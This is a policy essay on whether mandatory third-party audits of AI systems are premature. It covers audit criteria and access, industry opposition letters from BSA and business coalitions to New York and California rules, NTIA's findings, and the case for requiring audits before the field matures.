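# Prematurity arguments against mandatory AI audits and how they have held up

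## What an AI audit needs, and what it means to call a mandate premature

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds or runs it, against stated requirements. Companies have long paid outsiders to audit their accounts. Since about 2021, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed, and sometimes passed, laws that extend a similar duty to AI by requiring companies to let an independent body check, for example, their hiring software for racial bias or their safeguards against misuse. Trade associations, some lawmakers and some researchers argue that these laws are premature because the field does not yet have agreed standards, qualified auditors or sound tests. Every version of this prematurity argument holds that something an audit needs is missing and should be in place before audits become mandatory.

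### The parts of an audit

Take a retailer that buys a résumé-ranking tool. The tool gives every application a score, and recruiters read only the applications above a cut-off.

Someone has to decide whether the auditor will examine the model alone, the whole system or the vendor's procedures. The model is the program that turns a résumé into a score. The whole system also includes the retailer's cut-off and the recruiter who reads the list. The vendor's procedures include how it tests new versions and handles complaints. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI tests, distinguishes model audits, application audits and governance audits along these lines. The choice can change the result, because a model may score men and women almost alike on average, but a very high cut-off can still turn that small difference into a wide gap among the people who get through. Most existing tools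 assess only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system.

The auditor then needs audit criteria, the requirements against which to judge the tool. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explains in her survey of the field, *Assessing AI* (2025), that tests for discrimination in American employment generally look for ratios below 0.8. The tool falls below that threshold, but it might do well by another criterion, such as whether high scorers turn out to be good employees. Many kinds of AI audit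 have no fixed pass mark. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and against which expectation of harm.

The auditor must be competent and independent. To keep auditors independent, a 2025 California bill, AB 1405, would bar them from holding any financial interest in a client beyond the fee and from working for the client in the year before or after the audit (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

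What even a good auditor can find out depends on access. Without the vendor's cooperation, an outsider can send the tool pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. This "black-box" testing may expose a bias against certain names, but it reveals nothing about the real applicants or the retailer's cut-off. The auditor needs records for that, and companies often hesitate to hand them over. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons, along with a fear of oversharing when nobody has defined what an auditor needs to see.

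The auditor then runs the test. *Audit Cards* reserves the word "evaluation" for this measurement, which is one step in the larger audit. Even for a simple ratio, the auditor has to decide how much data is enough and how to report the uncertainty. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and the tool had passed four men and three women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but one more successful woman would have closed the gap.

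An audit ends with the auditor's opinion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors with experience of New York City's hiring law, treats this opinion as the defining feature of a compliance audit, in which qualified professionals judge a system against transparent criteria, state whether it complies with a law or standard, and make part of the result public. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a deadline.

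Somebody must also act on the opinion. The vendor might retrain the model, the retailer might cancel the contract, a regulator might impose a fine, or a rejected applicant might use the report in court. Bogen observes that nearly all the stated goals of AI assessment depend on it somehow pushing companies to fix what it finds, but that assumptions about how this will happen "differ dramatically".

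### Audits and their neighbours

Several other activities resemble an audit and often borrow its name. Applied to the résumé tool, they look like this:

| Activity | Who does it | What they judge the tool against | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The vendor's or retailer's own staff | Whatever the company chooses | Advice to managers |
| Impact assessment | The vendor or retailer | A list of risks, sometimes one set by law | A documented account of possible harms and planned remedies |
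| Outside evaluation | Researchers or testers from elsewhere | A test, often with no pass mark | Measurements |
| Third-party audit | A body independent of both vendor and retailer | Stated audit criteria | An opinion on whether the tool or company meets them |
| Certification | A certifying body | A published standard | A certificate that customers can rely on |

An impact assessment is normally done in advance. Computer Weekly reported that British officials have used the term "impact evaluation" for the same exercise done afterwards. Certification often depends on accreditation, in which an authority confirms that the certifying body is competent.

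Bogen found that auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), evaluation and assurance are "often used interchangeably". One reason is that the same measurement can be part of any of them. The vendor's own engineers could compute the 0.75 with the same arithmetic as an auditor. The difference is who chose the question and who controls publication. Bringing in outsiders doesn't by itself make an exercise an audit. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessors who mainly add expertise or capacity to a developer's own testing and do little to check the developer's safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose clearer definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, evaluation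 measures the properties of a system or organisation, assessment covers either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives others assurance.

The loose meaning of "audit" also benefits some of the people involved, because the word sounds more reassuring than "internal review". In 2023 the legal scholar Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's qualities or risks. The ambiguity also confuses both sides of the debate over mandates, since someone who calls AI audits routine may mean a vendor's internal tests, while someone who calls them impossible may mean formal certification.

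### Three claims of fact, and a conclusion

The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechCA and others made the prematurity argument against California's AB 1405, telling legislators that the bill would impose mandatory audits before "comprehensive standards, qualified auditors, or clear oversight frameworks exist". This overstated the bill, which proposed a public register and conduct rules for auditors whose work other statutes required, but would not itself have ordered any company to undergo an audit. A related bill, AB 1018, contained a duty to hire such auditors. In its own letter of opposition, the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the hiring-software company Workday, identified the gaps as standards for conducting audits, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. It had been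 making the case since at least June 2023, when it told the federal government that the audit ecosystem was "not mature enough" for mandatory third-party audits.

Lists like these vary, but most of their items come down to missing standards, missing auditors or missing methods.

Without an audit standard, two honest auditors can reach different answers from the same data. One might count a résumé as "selected" when it clears the cut-off, and the other only when a recruiter opens it. The Alliance noted in its 2025 letter that one international committee had already published more than 20 AI-related standards, so the claim that no standards exist would have been false that summer. The narrower claim that there is no comprehensive standard for how to conduct an AI audit is much easier to defend. Parties can also write criteria for a single case, as in the US Justice Department's 2022 settlement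 with Meta over claims of discriminatory housing advertisements. The settlement set metrics for the company's ad-delivery system and required an outside reviewer to check compliance with them.

The claim about auditors can mean that there are too few of them, or that buyers cannot tell which ones are good. Faveri and colleagues made the first argument in 2024, when they judged the pool of talent to be far smaller than the demand. British figures from 2025 fit the second better. The UK government counted over 524 companies in its AI assurance market, although independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of it. Certificates of individual competence existed, but no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service had issued any.

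Missing methods would be the hardest gap to fill, because a committee can write a standard even if the test it relies on does not work. In comments collected in NTIA's *Required evaluations*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, called third-party audits "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias". There is evidence for this worry even where data are plentiful. Bogen recounts how the lender Upstart and an independent monitor reached an impasse over how to decide whether a less discriminatory model existed. They disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty. In a review of AI auditing research, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, gathered in late 2024, for audits that looked beyond the model to the wider system. They found 58, and nearly two thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

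These are all factual claims, and people who accept them draw different conclusions. Faveri and colleagues warned that policymakers "cannot assume that audit capacity will exist", then recommended public money for training and a legal minimum for auditors' credentials. The British government thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature", and chose to convene a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which advises the president on technology policy, reported in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before criteria were agreed. It still recommended that regulators with the authority to do so require them for designated high-risk systems.

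Opponents of a mandate need another premise to get from "the field is not ready" to "do not mandate". One possible premise is that audits under these conditions will be expensive and inconsistent, and the money will buy little. Another is that a bad audit can do harm that having no audit would avoid, by lending false credibility or by fixing a poor method in law. The Business Software Alliance (2026) raised the concern about methods when it warned that a state scheme for designating auditors risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies". A third premise is that other steps should come first. In the same letter, the Alliance argued that legislators should decide where independent verification is needed before they set up a system to govern the verifiers, using impact assessments and risk management programmes for high-risk systems. Each premise needs its own evidence, because proof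 that auditors are scarce does not show that a law would waste money or fail to produce more auditors.

### How to score a claim of unreadiness

Three questions apply to every such claim in the debates that follow. Was it accurate when it was made? Is it accurate in late 2026? And where an audit law disappointed, was the cause a missing standard, auditor or method, or something else? A claim that was true in 2023 can be out of date three years later. Causes are harder to establish. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen et al., Center for Democracy & Technology, 2026) judges that New York City's hiring law was probably "scoped too narrowly" to change what employers do. If that is right, a better audit standard alone would not have made the law effective.

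The answers also depend on how much assurance an audit must provide. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist in December 2025, but they counted an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Someone who needs only that level could fairly call auditing available, but someone who needs enough certainty to rule out deception by the company could not.

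Some claims may also be true because no mandate exists. Few people train for work that nobody has to buy, and standards committees have less reason to hurry when no law will refer to their text. A shortage of auditors in a place with no audit law is therefore weak evidence about what would happen under one. The Alliance's two letters show how the argument can become circular. In 2025 it opposed audit requirements partly because no robust framework governed auditors' conduct, and in 2026 it called a framework for auditors premature partly because California had no general audit requirement. The Alliance does propose relying on international standards and existing accreditation processes, which may resolve the problem.

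Most of the record comes from three debates. One is about hiring, where New York City requires certain software to be audited every year for bias, meaning differences in outcome by sex and by race or ethnicity. People disagree about whether the law had weak results because the auditing profession wasn't ready or because of how the city wrote and enforced its rules.

Researchers had a usable test early for biometric software, such as facial recognition, which identifies or classifies people by their bodies. The Gender Shades study compared error rates across sex and skin tone, and its researchers credit this approach with leading three major vendors to narrow the gaps. The European Union's AI Act adds formal conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Where the law calls for notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess products before sale, it is unclear whether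 they will be ready.

Illinois's 2026 law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to hire independent auditors every year, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The claim that audit methods are missing is strongest for these models, because they can change within weeks and an auditor may have to judge dangers that have not yet occurred.

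## The case for waiting

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) made its fullest case against mandatory outside audits in *Enhancing AI Accountability*, an October 2024 paper by Shaundra Watson, a BSA policy director and former Federal Trade Commission lawyer. Watson grants that outside audits are common in finance and cybersecurity, and that some companies will want an AI audit for commercial reasons. But Watson argues that requiring one "may not be workable now" because the field lacks comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources.

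### Standards, supervision and supply

Standards allow people to compare one audit with another. In its January 2023 comments on New York City's revised draft rules for yearly bias audits of hiring software, BSA predicted that without common standards, companies would shop around for auditors whose methods and criteria suited them, and the quality of audits would tend to follow their price. A job applicant who read favourable audits of two tools could not tell whether the tools were fair or the auditors were lenient.

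New York's draft did prescribe formulas for selection rates and impact ratios. BSA replied that formulas could not replace a standard that many parties had agreed on, and that missing demographic data could distort the results. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and only 750 state their sex and race. For illustration, say the tool selects 100 of the 400 men in that group and 70 of the 350 women. The rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.8. If the other 250 applicants are 125 men, with 40 selected, and 125 women, with 20 selected, the ratio for all 1,000 is about 0.71, but the auditor can calculate only the 0.8. BSA called such a result "statistically meaningless". That overstates the problem, since data on 750 applicants can still reveal a large gap, but two auditors without shared instructions might well treat the missing data differently.

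Watson's model for supervising auditors is financial auditing. American securities law requires public companies to hire independent auditors, who check financial statements against accepted accounting standards. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee these auditors. Audit firms must register with the board, follow its ethics and independence rules, and submit to inspections. The board can discipline them, and it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can therefore put some trust in an auditor's opinion even if they know nothing about the auditor. For AI, Watson could cite little more than an American standards institute that accredited companies to certify others against international AI standards.

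Watson advises legislators to pick out the parts of financial auditing that an AI regime would need rather than copy the oversight board, noting that financial audits protect investors in a highly regulated setting unlike that of AI. The paper also compares AI auditing with cybersecurity, where independent audits are generally voluntary. Companies buy them because customers ask for proof that their data are safe, and because some states give legal protection to companies that meet recognised standards. The comparison suggests that auditing can grow without a general mandate once good standards exist.

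The third gap is in resources. Watson expected that few auditors would understand complex AI systems at first, so audits would take longer. Public test data and the computing power for a rigorous evaluation might also be lacking.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a business coalition against AB 1018, a California bill that would have required developers of automated decision systems to hire independent auditors from January 2030. The Chamber (2025) called the auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and thought that only one company might offer the service the bill required. It argued that auditors could charge inflated fees if a law forced many buyers to compete for so few sellers.

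The obvious compromise is a delayed start, which gives new auditors time to enter the market. The coalition rejected it, writing that a five-year delay merely "kicks" its concerns "down the road". BSA (2025) made a similar point in a letter to the state Senate about AB 1405, the companion bill on registering auditors. It cited the same three deficiencies and saw "no guarantee" that the field would evolve enough by 2027, when the bill's requirements would take effect. A legislature that sets a date in advance has to predict when the field will be ready, and if the prediction is wrong, companies can comply only by buying poor audits.

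According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025), opponents of AB 1405 warned that costly, inconsistent and possibly ineffective audits could damage trust in both AI and the auditing process. This gives people who want good audits their own reason to wait, because a profession that starts badly may struggle to recover its reputation.

### Secrets, small firms and state rules

Other objections would apply even if good auditors were available. An outside audit requires a company to give the auditor sensitive information. The usual worry is trade secrets, but in hiring the information also belongs to applicants. BSA complained in 2023 that New York's draft rules would have employers give auditors personal data on job candidates without limiting what the auditors did with it. An audit firm could conceivably sell the data or reuse it commercially. The data might also be split among several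 employers, and contracts might prevent the hiring tool's vendor from collecting it.

Watson argued that small and medium-sized companies often cannot afford to prepare for and pay for an audit, so a mandate would favour large competitors. The California coalition pointed out that AB 1018 could reach small businesses that had not built a system themselves. In certain circumstances, a business that used a system to make decisions about more than 6,000 people in three years would take on the developer's duties, including the audit. The coalition also argued that the bill duplicated oversight. The developer would first evaluate its own system, the auditor would then check whether the developer had done so properly, and three public bodies, including the Attorney General, could already enforce the same requirements.

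BSA's letter on AB 1405 also objects to states writing audit rules at all. International committees normally develop technical standards over years, after experts have done preliminary research, and American policy has long favoured using those standards over writing national substitutes. BSA called AB 1405 and AB 1018 together "an end-run" around that process. TechNet, another technology trade group, later warned that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes and that a company operating in several states might face technically incompatible sets of "best practices", according to a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

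In the meantime, BSA supports laws that would require developers and users of high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Companies already know these assessments from privacy and environmental work, and Watson lists their advantages. They make engineers consider matters such as whether the training data represent the people affected, and they leave a record that colleagues can use to escalate a problem. They keep secrets inside the company, and existing staff can do much of the work. A regulator that suspects wrongdoing can demand the documents during an investigation.

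But an impact assessment also needs some way to measure bias or error, and a company's own staff have no better standard to work from than an outsider would. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made this reply in its April analysis of AB 1405, which called developers' tests of their own systems "equally unregulated". A defender of impact assessments could answer that a bad method does more damage in an audit, because outsiders are meant to rely on an audit's result, while an impact assessment is meant to help a company find and record its own problems.

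Only some of these objections are about timing. Standards can appear, supervisors can start work, and more people can train as auditors. Audits will still require sharing secrets, although binding duties of confidentiality might make that less risky. Anyone who accepts the coalition's claim that developers are best placed to assess their own systems would reject mandatory audits even in a mature field. Watson does name a condition, which is that legislators should not require audits "before there are consensus-based, international standards". Once those exist, legislators should "also consider" the effects on smaller companies and the supply of data and computing power. Meeting the condition would therefore reopen the question without committing BSA to support a mandate.

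The California Chamber, TechNet and two other groups opposed AB 1405 as a coalition, and they came closer to describing an auditing field that would satisfy them. The Assembly committee quotes them asking for certified professionals who are bound by standards, owe their clients confidentiality, and face legal consequences for misconduct. AB 1405 would have introduced some such conduct rules, but the coalition thought its professional requirements were too weak to be meaningful.

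### Agreement from outside industry

The argument is harder to dismiss because the European Commission, not just the companies facing audits, used similar reasoning. When it proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the Commission wanted most providers of high-risk systems to check their own compliance, partly because expertise in auditing AI was only then accumulating.

In November 2022 Andrew Grotto, a Stanford academic and former White House cybersecurity official, wrote that "[t]he AI audit ecosystem is immature, at best". BSA quoted this to New York two months later. Grotto also ran a firm that advised on technology policy and risk, so he had some connection to the market, but no obvious reason to understate how ready auditors were.

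The American telecommunications agency NTIA heard from both sides before it published its report on AI accountability in March 2024. NTIA groups the arguments against required evaluations into two main kinds, the lack of standards and the costs, especially for smaller businesses. HRPA, a human resources group, told the agency that "[m]ature, auditable, and accepted standards" for evaluating bias did not yet exist, and that audits could deepen mistrust of AI and infringe intellectual property rights. TechNet called it "premature" to mandate independent audits. The Business Roundtable and the Developers Alliance wanted companies to assess themselves, a position that does not depend on how mature auditing is.

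The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, listed what the money pays for: technical and legal expertise, people who understand how a system affects those around it, data creation and labelling, and computing power. The Certification Working Group replied that the expense was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. NTIA thought the costs were manageable. Among other steps, it suggested that auditors could ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data, and that a common board could save everyone the expense of writing separate standards.

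NTIA conceded more on standards. In passages that Watson quotes, it wrote that a "current dearth of consensus technical standards" made audits less useful, and that internal evaluations were "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations". So NTIA shared much of BSA's view of the facts in 2024, but it recommended audits for high-risk systems, reasoning that a requirement would encourage better evaluation.

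That summer, members of Congress raised the claim about missing methods against California's SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models. In a letter to the bill's author on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill would hold developers to guidance that did not yet exist, and that nobody had the standardised tests needed to establish with confidence that a system could cause the "critical harm" the bill described.

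Eight Californian members of Congress, including Lofgren, raised their concerns with the governor on 15 August. State legislators then amended the bill substantially. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the changes four days later but repeated the objection, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Anna Eshoo, a former member of the science committee, sat on the House AI task force.

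SB 1047 would also have required third-party audits, though neither of the August letters to state legislators mentions them. Lofgren's argument applies to audits indirectly, because an auditor cannot reliably confirm that a model is safe if nobody has a valid test of safety. An auditor could still check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

Business groups had made a related case about the bill in March. The Computer and Communications Industry Association and seven other organisations argued that California should first let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, complete its work (CCIA, 2024). They also said the bill as it then stood created a "catch-22", because developers had to establish that a model was safe before training it but needed to train it in order to test it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, called the requirements "premature"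 in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and cited Lofgren's concerns. Neither letter mentions auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted it, he called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" but rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe.

Some people who wanted more audits plainly conceded parts of the case for waiting. The Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote both AB 1018 and AB 1405, but the committee's April 2025 analysis called the field "nascent" and acknowledged that "no consensus framework exists" for conducting an AI audit. The analysis disputed that there was a shortage of auditors, naming Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl among many existing firms and crediting New York's law for most of the growth in their number.

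Three months later the committee proposed yearly audits for large AI developers in SB 53. The committee's analyst, Bennett (2025), explained in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* that the requirement would begin in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The state's business coalition dismissed the delayed start a month later.

The California Board of Accountancy, which regulates the state's accountants, had no AI products to defend. It told legislators that the bill AB 1405 would probably create "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits" and in how auditors carried them out. The developer Anthropic, which favoured outside testing, wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and wanted to build a prototype testing regime to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive was calling for mandatory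 tests by qualified third parties.

### What BSA told New York, twice

BSA's filings in New York raise a question about motive. The city's 2021 law required an independent auditor, and officials had to define "independent". Their first draft rules let a company's own employees do the audit if they had no part in developing or using the tool.

In its *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Proposed Rules* (24 October 2022), BSA wrote that the draft "appropriately" treated such employees as competent to conduct a bias audit. It did ask for changes, including permission to publish a general statement about adverse impact instead of the selection rates and ratios for every group. It did not object that auditing standards were missing or that the field was immature.

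The city then revised the draft to exclude all employees. On 23 January 2023 BSA responded that there was "currently no consensus on AI auditing standards", that international standards bodies were only in the early phases of their AI projects, and that no professional organisation governed or trained third-party AI auditors. It concluded that requiring third-party audits was not "feasible" and asked the city to restore the earlier definition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote the same day that there were no "universal standards and certifications" for third-party audits, and made the same request.

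The sequence of events strongly suggests that BSA objected because employees were excluded, not because it had discovered something new about standards. An employee who conducts a bias audit needs a standard as much as an outsider does, and BSA had been content to let employees proceed without one. Its proposed remedy would not have supplied a standard either, but it would have spared BSA's members the expense of outside auditors and the need to share data with them.

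Part of the change can be read more generously. When the draft let companies use their own staff, the lack of professional rules for outside auditors mattered little, so BSA had no need to mention it. Using outside auditors also creates a risk that companies will shop for a lenient opinion, although employers can pressure their own staff too.

BSA's motive is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, but it does not make them false. Whether the international committees had agreed on a standard by January 2023 does not depend on what BSA hoped to gain by raising the point. Grotto had reached a similar judgement before the city excluded employees in its revised draft.

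BSA's description of the gap in standards changed as standards work advanced. In 2023 it said that no consensus existed. In October 2024 Watson acknowledged "a few" international AI standards and a draft on audits, but said the field lacked comprehensive ones. BSA has also applied the argument to voluntary audits. In August 2026 it opposed SB 813, a California bill on designating organisations to verify AI systems, even though amendments made the day before had made clear that no company would have to undergo an audit. BSA said that a state framework "remains premature". It feared that courts would treat an audit as relevant evidence, which could push companies into buying one defensively, and it criticised the bill for not requiring verifiers to have a minimum level of experience. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the following month, CIO Dive reported.

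### The claims on record

Each row of this table gives a claim as its speaker made it and the evidence that would show it was wrong at the time. The letters about SB 1047 concern the safety standards and tests that an audit would depend on, not auditors themselves.

| Date | Speaker | Debate | What the speaker said was missing | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission | Proposal for the EU AI Act | Expertise in auditing AI, then only accumulating | Enough competent assessors in 2021 to check most high-risk systems |
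| November 2022 | Andrew Grotto, as quoted by BSA | Federal policy | Criteria that an auditor could apply; an ecosystem "immature, at best" | Accepted criteria already in regular use |
| 23 January 2023 | BSA | New York City's hiring rules | Consensus on auditing standards; a professional body for AI auditors | An agreed standard and a working professional body at that date |
| 23 January 2023 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | New York City's hiring rules | "Universal standards and certifications" for third-party audits | A generally recognised certificate for AI auditors |
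| March 2024 | HRPA, as quoted by NTIA | Federal accountability policy | Mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias | A bias standard that auditors and employers already accepted |
| March 2024 | NTIA, as quoted by BSA | Federal accountability policy | Consensus technical standards for evaluations | Such standards in use for the main high-risk systems |
| 26 March 2024 | CCIA and seven other groups | California's SB 1047 | Finished federal work on safety standards | Usable federal guidance already in print |
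| 7 August 2024 | Zoe Lofgren for the House Science Committee Democrats | California's SB 1047 | Developed standards, benchmarks and evaluations | A validated test of whether a model can cause the harms in the bill |
| October 2024 | BSA | Mandatory audits in general | Comprehensive standards, a conduct framework, sufficient resources | All three in place; disproving one would leave the others |
| April 2025 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | California's AB 1405 | A consensus framework for conducting an AI audit | A framework that most auditors followed |
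| July 2025 | Bennett, for the same committee | California's SB 53 | An auditing industry large enough to meet demand | Enough qualified firms in 2025 to audit every large developer |
| 13 August 2025 | California Chamber of Commerce and allies | California's AB 1018 | An auditing industry; qualified and trusted auditors | A count showing many qualified firms offering the required service |
| 14 August 2025 | BSA | California's AB 1405 | The same three things as in October 2024, with "no guarantee" of them by 2027 | For the present gaps, evidence that they had closed; for the forecast, see below |
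| 25 August 2026 | Business Software Alliance | California's SB 813 | Assurance practices mature enough for a state to designate verifiers | Settled methods for the kinds of system that verifiers would examine |

Lofgren's claim is much easier to check than BSA's, because it concerns a particular test that nobody had. BSA's terms "comprehensive", "robust" and "sufficient" set no threshold, so two people could agree on every fact about AI auditing and still disagree about whether BSA was right. The "no guarantee" forecast is even harder to check, because it would remain true even if the field matured on schedule. It needs an estimate of how likely failure is, which BSA did not give.

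Estimates of the industry's size depend on which auditing services are counted. On the day the California coalition called the industry virtually non-existent, Miller (2025) reported for the news service MLex that "only a handful of companies" audited automated decision tools for their makers. The Assembly committee had found "many" firms four months earlier, but it was counting AI auditors of all kinds.

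The table also has more rows than independent observers. In letters dated the same day, BSA and the US Chamber asked New York for the same replacement wording on publishing results. The coalition's letter on AB 1405 lists the same three things that BSA said were lacking, in nearly the same words. This repetition shows that the groups agreed on a position, but it adds little evidence about the state of auditing beyond what the first group offered. Grotto, NTIA and the Assembly committee are more credible on the facts because none of them was defending a company against an audit.

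## The case for requiring audits before the field is ready

Supporters of immediate audit laws often accept much of what BSA and its allies say about the lack of standards and auditors, but they disagree about the cause. They think the field is immature largely because companies do not have to buy audits, so a legislature that waits for the field to mature delays one of the things that would help it do so.

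### How the circle closes

In a city with no audit law, the vendor of a résumé-ranking tool has little reason to buy an independent audit. The audit costs money and may reveal a racial gap that a rejected applicant could use in court. If rival vendors skip audits too, the vendor loses few sales by going without one. Most vendors therefore don't buy audits, and few people can make a living as AI auditors. Those who do often work under confidentiality agreements, so they can't easily compare methods or learn from each other's mistakes. A standards committee then has little tested practice to write down. When a legislator proposes an audit law, opponents can truthfully say that standards and auditors are lacking. If the bill fails, vendors still have little reason to buy audits.

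For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did AI audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit, 16 of them as hired outsiders. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. The auditors ranked clients' unwillingness to have an audit and the cost of one as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said that many companies' lawyers felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. Cathy O'Neil, head of the audit firm ORCAA, said audits "won't happen until there's the right leverage", which might come from regulators, lawsuits or threats to a company's reputation.

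In the same survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require AI audits. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had sought out people already involved in auditing, some of whom sold audits. But it shows that people who knew the field's weaknesses well did not see them as a reason to delay requiring audits.

Customers, insurers and courts can also create demand for audits, so the field may be able to mature without a mandate. BSA compares AI auditing with cybersecurity, where auditing grew without a general mandate. Brundage and colleagues doubt that customer demand will be enough for frontier AI, since some developers do not sell to businesses or release products at all, and others may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners.

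The argument also explains the shortage of auditors better than the shortage of methods. A lack of paying customers leads directly to a lack of auditors, but university researchers can develop tests without customers. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, a law that makes companies pay for a test will not by itself produce one.

### Who decides when the field is ready

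BSA would consider a mandate only if consensus-based, international standards exist. Supporters of mandates distrust this condition because the companies that an audit law would regulate also help write the standards. A well-funded member can slow a consensus-based committee by repeatedly objecting, then cite the lack of consensus to a legislature. In a joint report quoted by NTIA, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC objected to any regime that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry". People harmed by algorithms rarely sit on these committees, according to *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024).

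This argument is about incentives, and accusing developers of stalling would require evidence that they have done so. Other businesses, including traditional auditors, also have an interest in the standards. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the European and British laws on online platforms and warned that ambitious auditing methods could be lost to the "standardising grip of traditional auditors". Their warning applies to fields where audits are already mandatory, so passing a law does not remove the problem.

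Some parts of an audit standard are choices that waiting will not settle. Reid Blackman, head of the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot be fair by every metric at once, so somebody has to decide which one matters for a given use. For the résumé tool, that might mean choosing between equal selection rates for men and women and equally accurate predictions about them. A legislature has at least as good a claim to make that choice as a technical committee does.

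Existing law already sets some of the standards an audit could use. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest that an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in American housing, rather than whether the platform is biased.

The history of financial auditing, which BSA uses as its model, also complicates the idea that supervision of auditors must come before a mandate. Companies that sell securities to the public have had to provide audited accounts since the 1930s, but Congress added the oversight board only in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. A mandate can therefore come long before the institutions BSA wants,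 but the delay may harm the people who rely on the audits.

### What supporters would build

*Outsider Oversight* is the most detailed plan for those institutions. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, food, health and environmental protection, and asked which features made audits more reliable.

In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who could choose their own inspectors picked lenient ones. Raji and colleagues therefore see benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or in paying them from a common fund.

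Researchers who examined audit systems in other fields call lack of access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. Every system they examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and they think AI companies could do the same without exposing their secrets. In its face recognition tests, for instance, the American standards institute NIST has companies run their models through a special software interface.

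They also favour accrediting auditors, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups. They prefer this to government licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services. A national oversight board would set expectations for audits and could discipline auditors or bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A public system for reporting harm would help select audit targets, and a registry would hold the audit results.

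Raji and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether legislation or self-regulation should bring this about. Their evidence concerns how to design audits, and they warn that "[t]he mere insistence for audits is not enough", which BSA could also quote.

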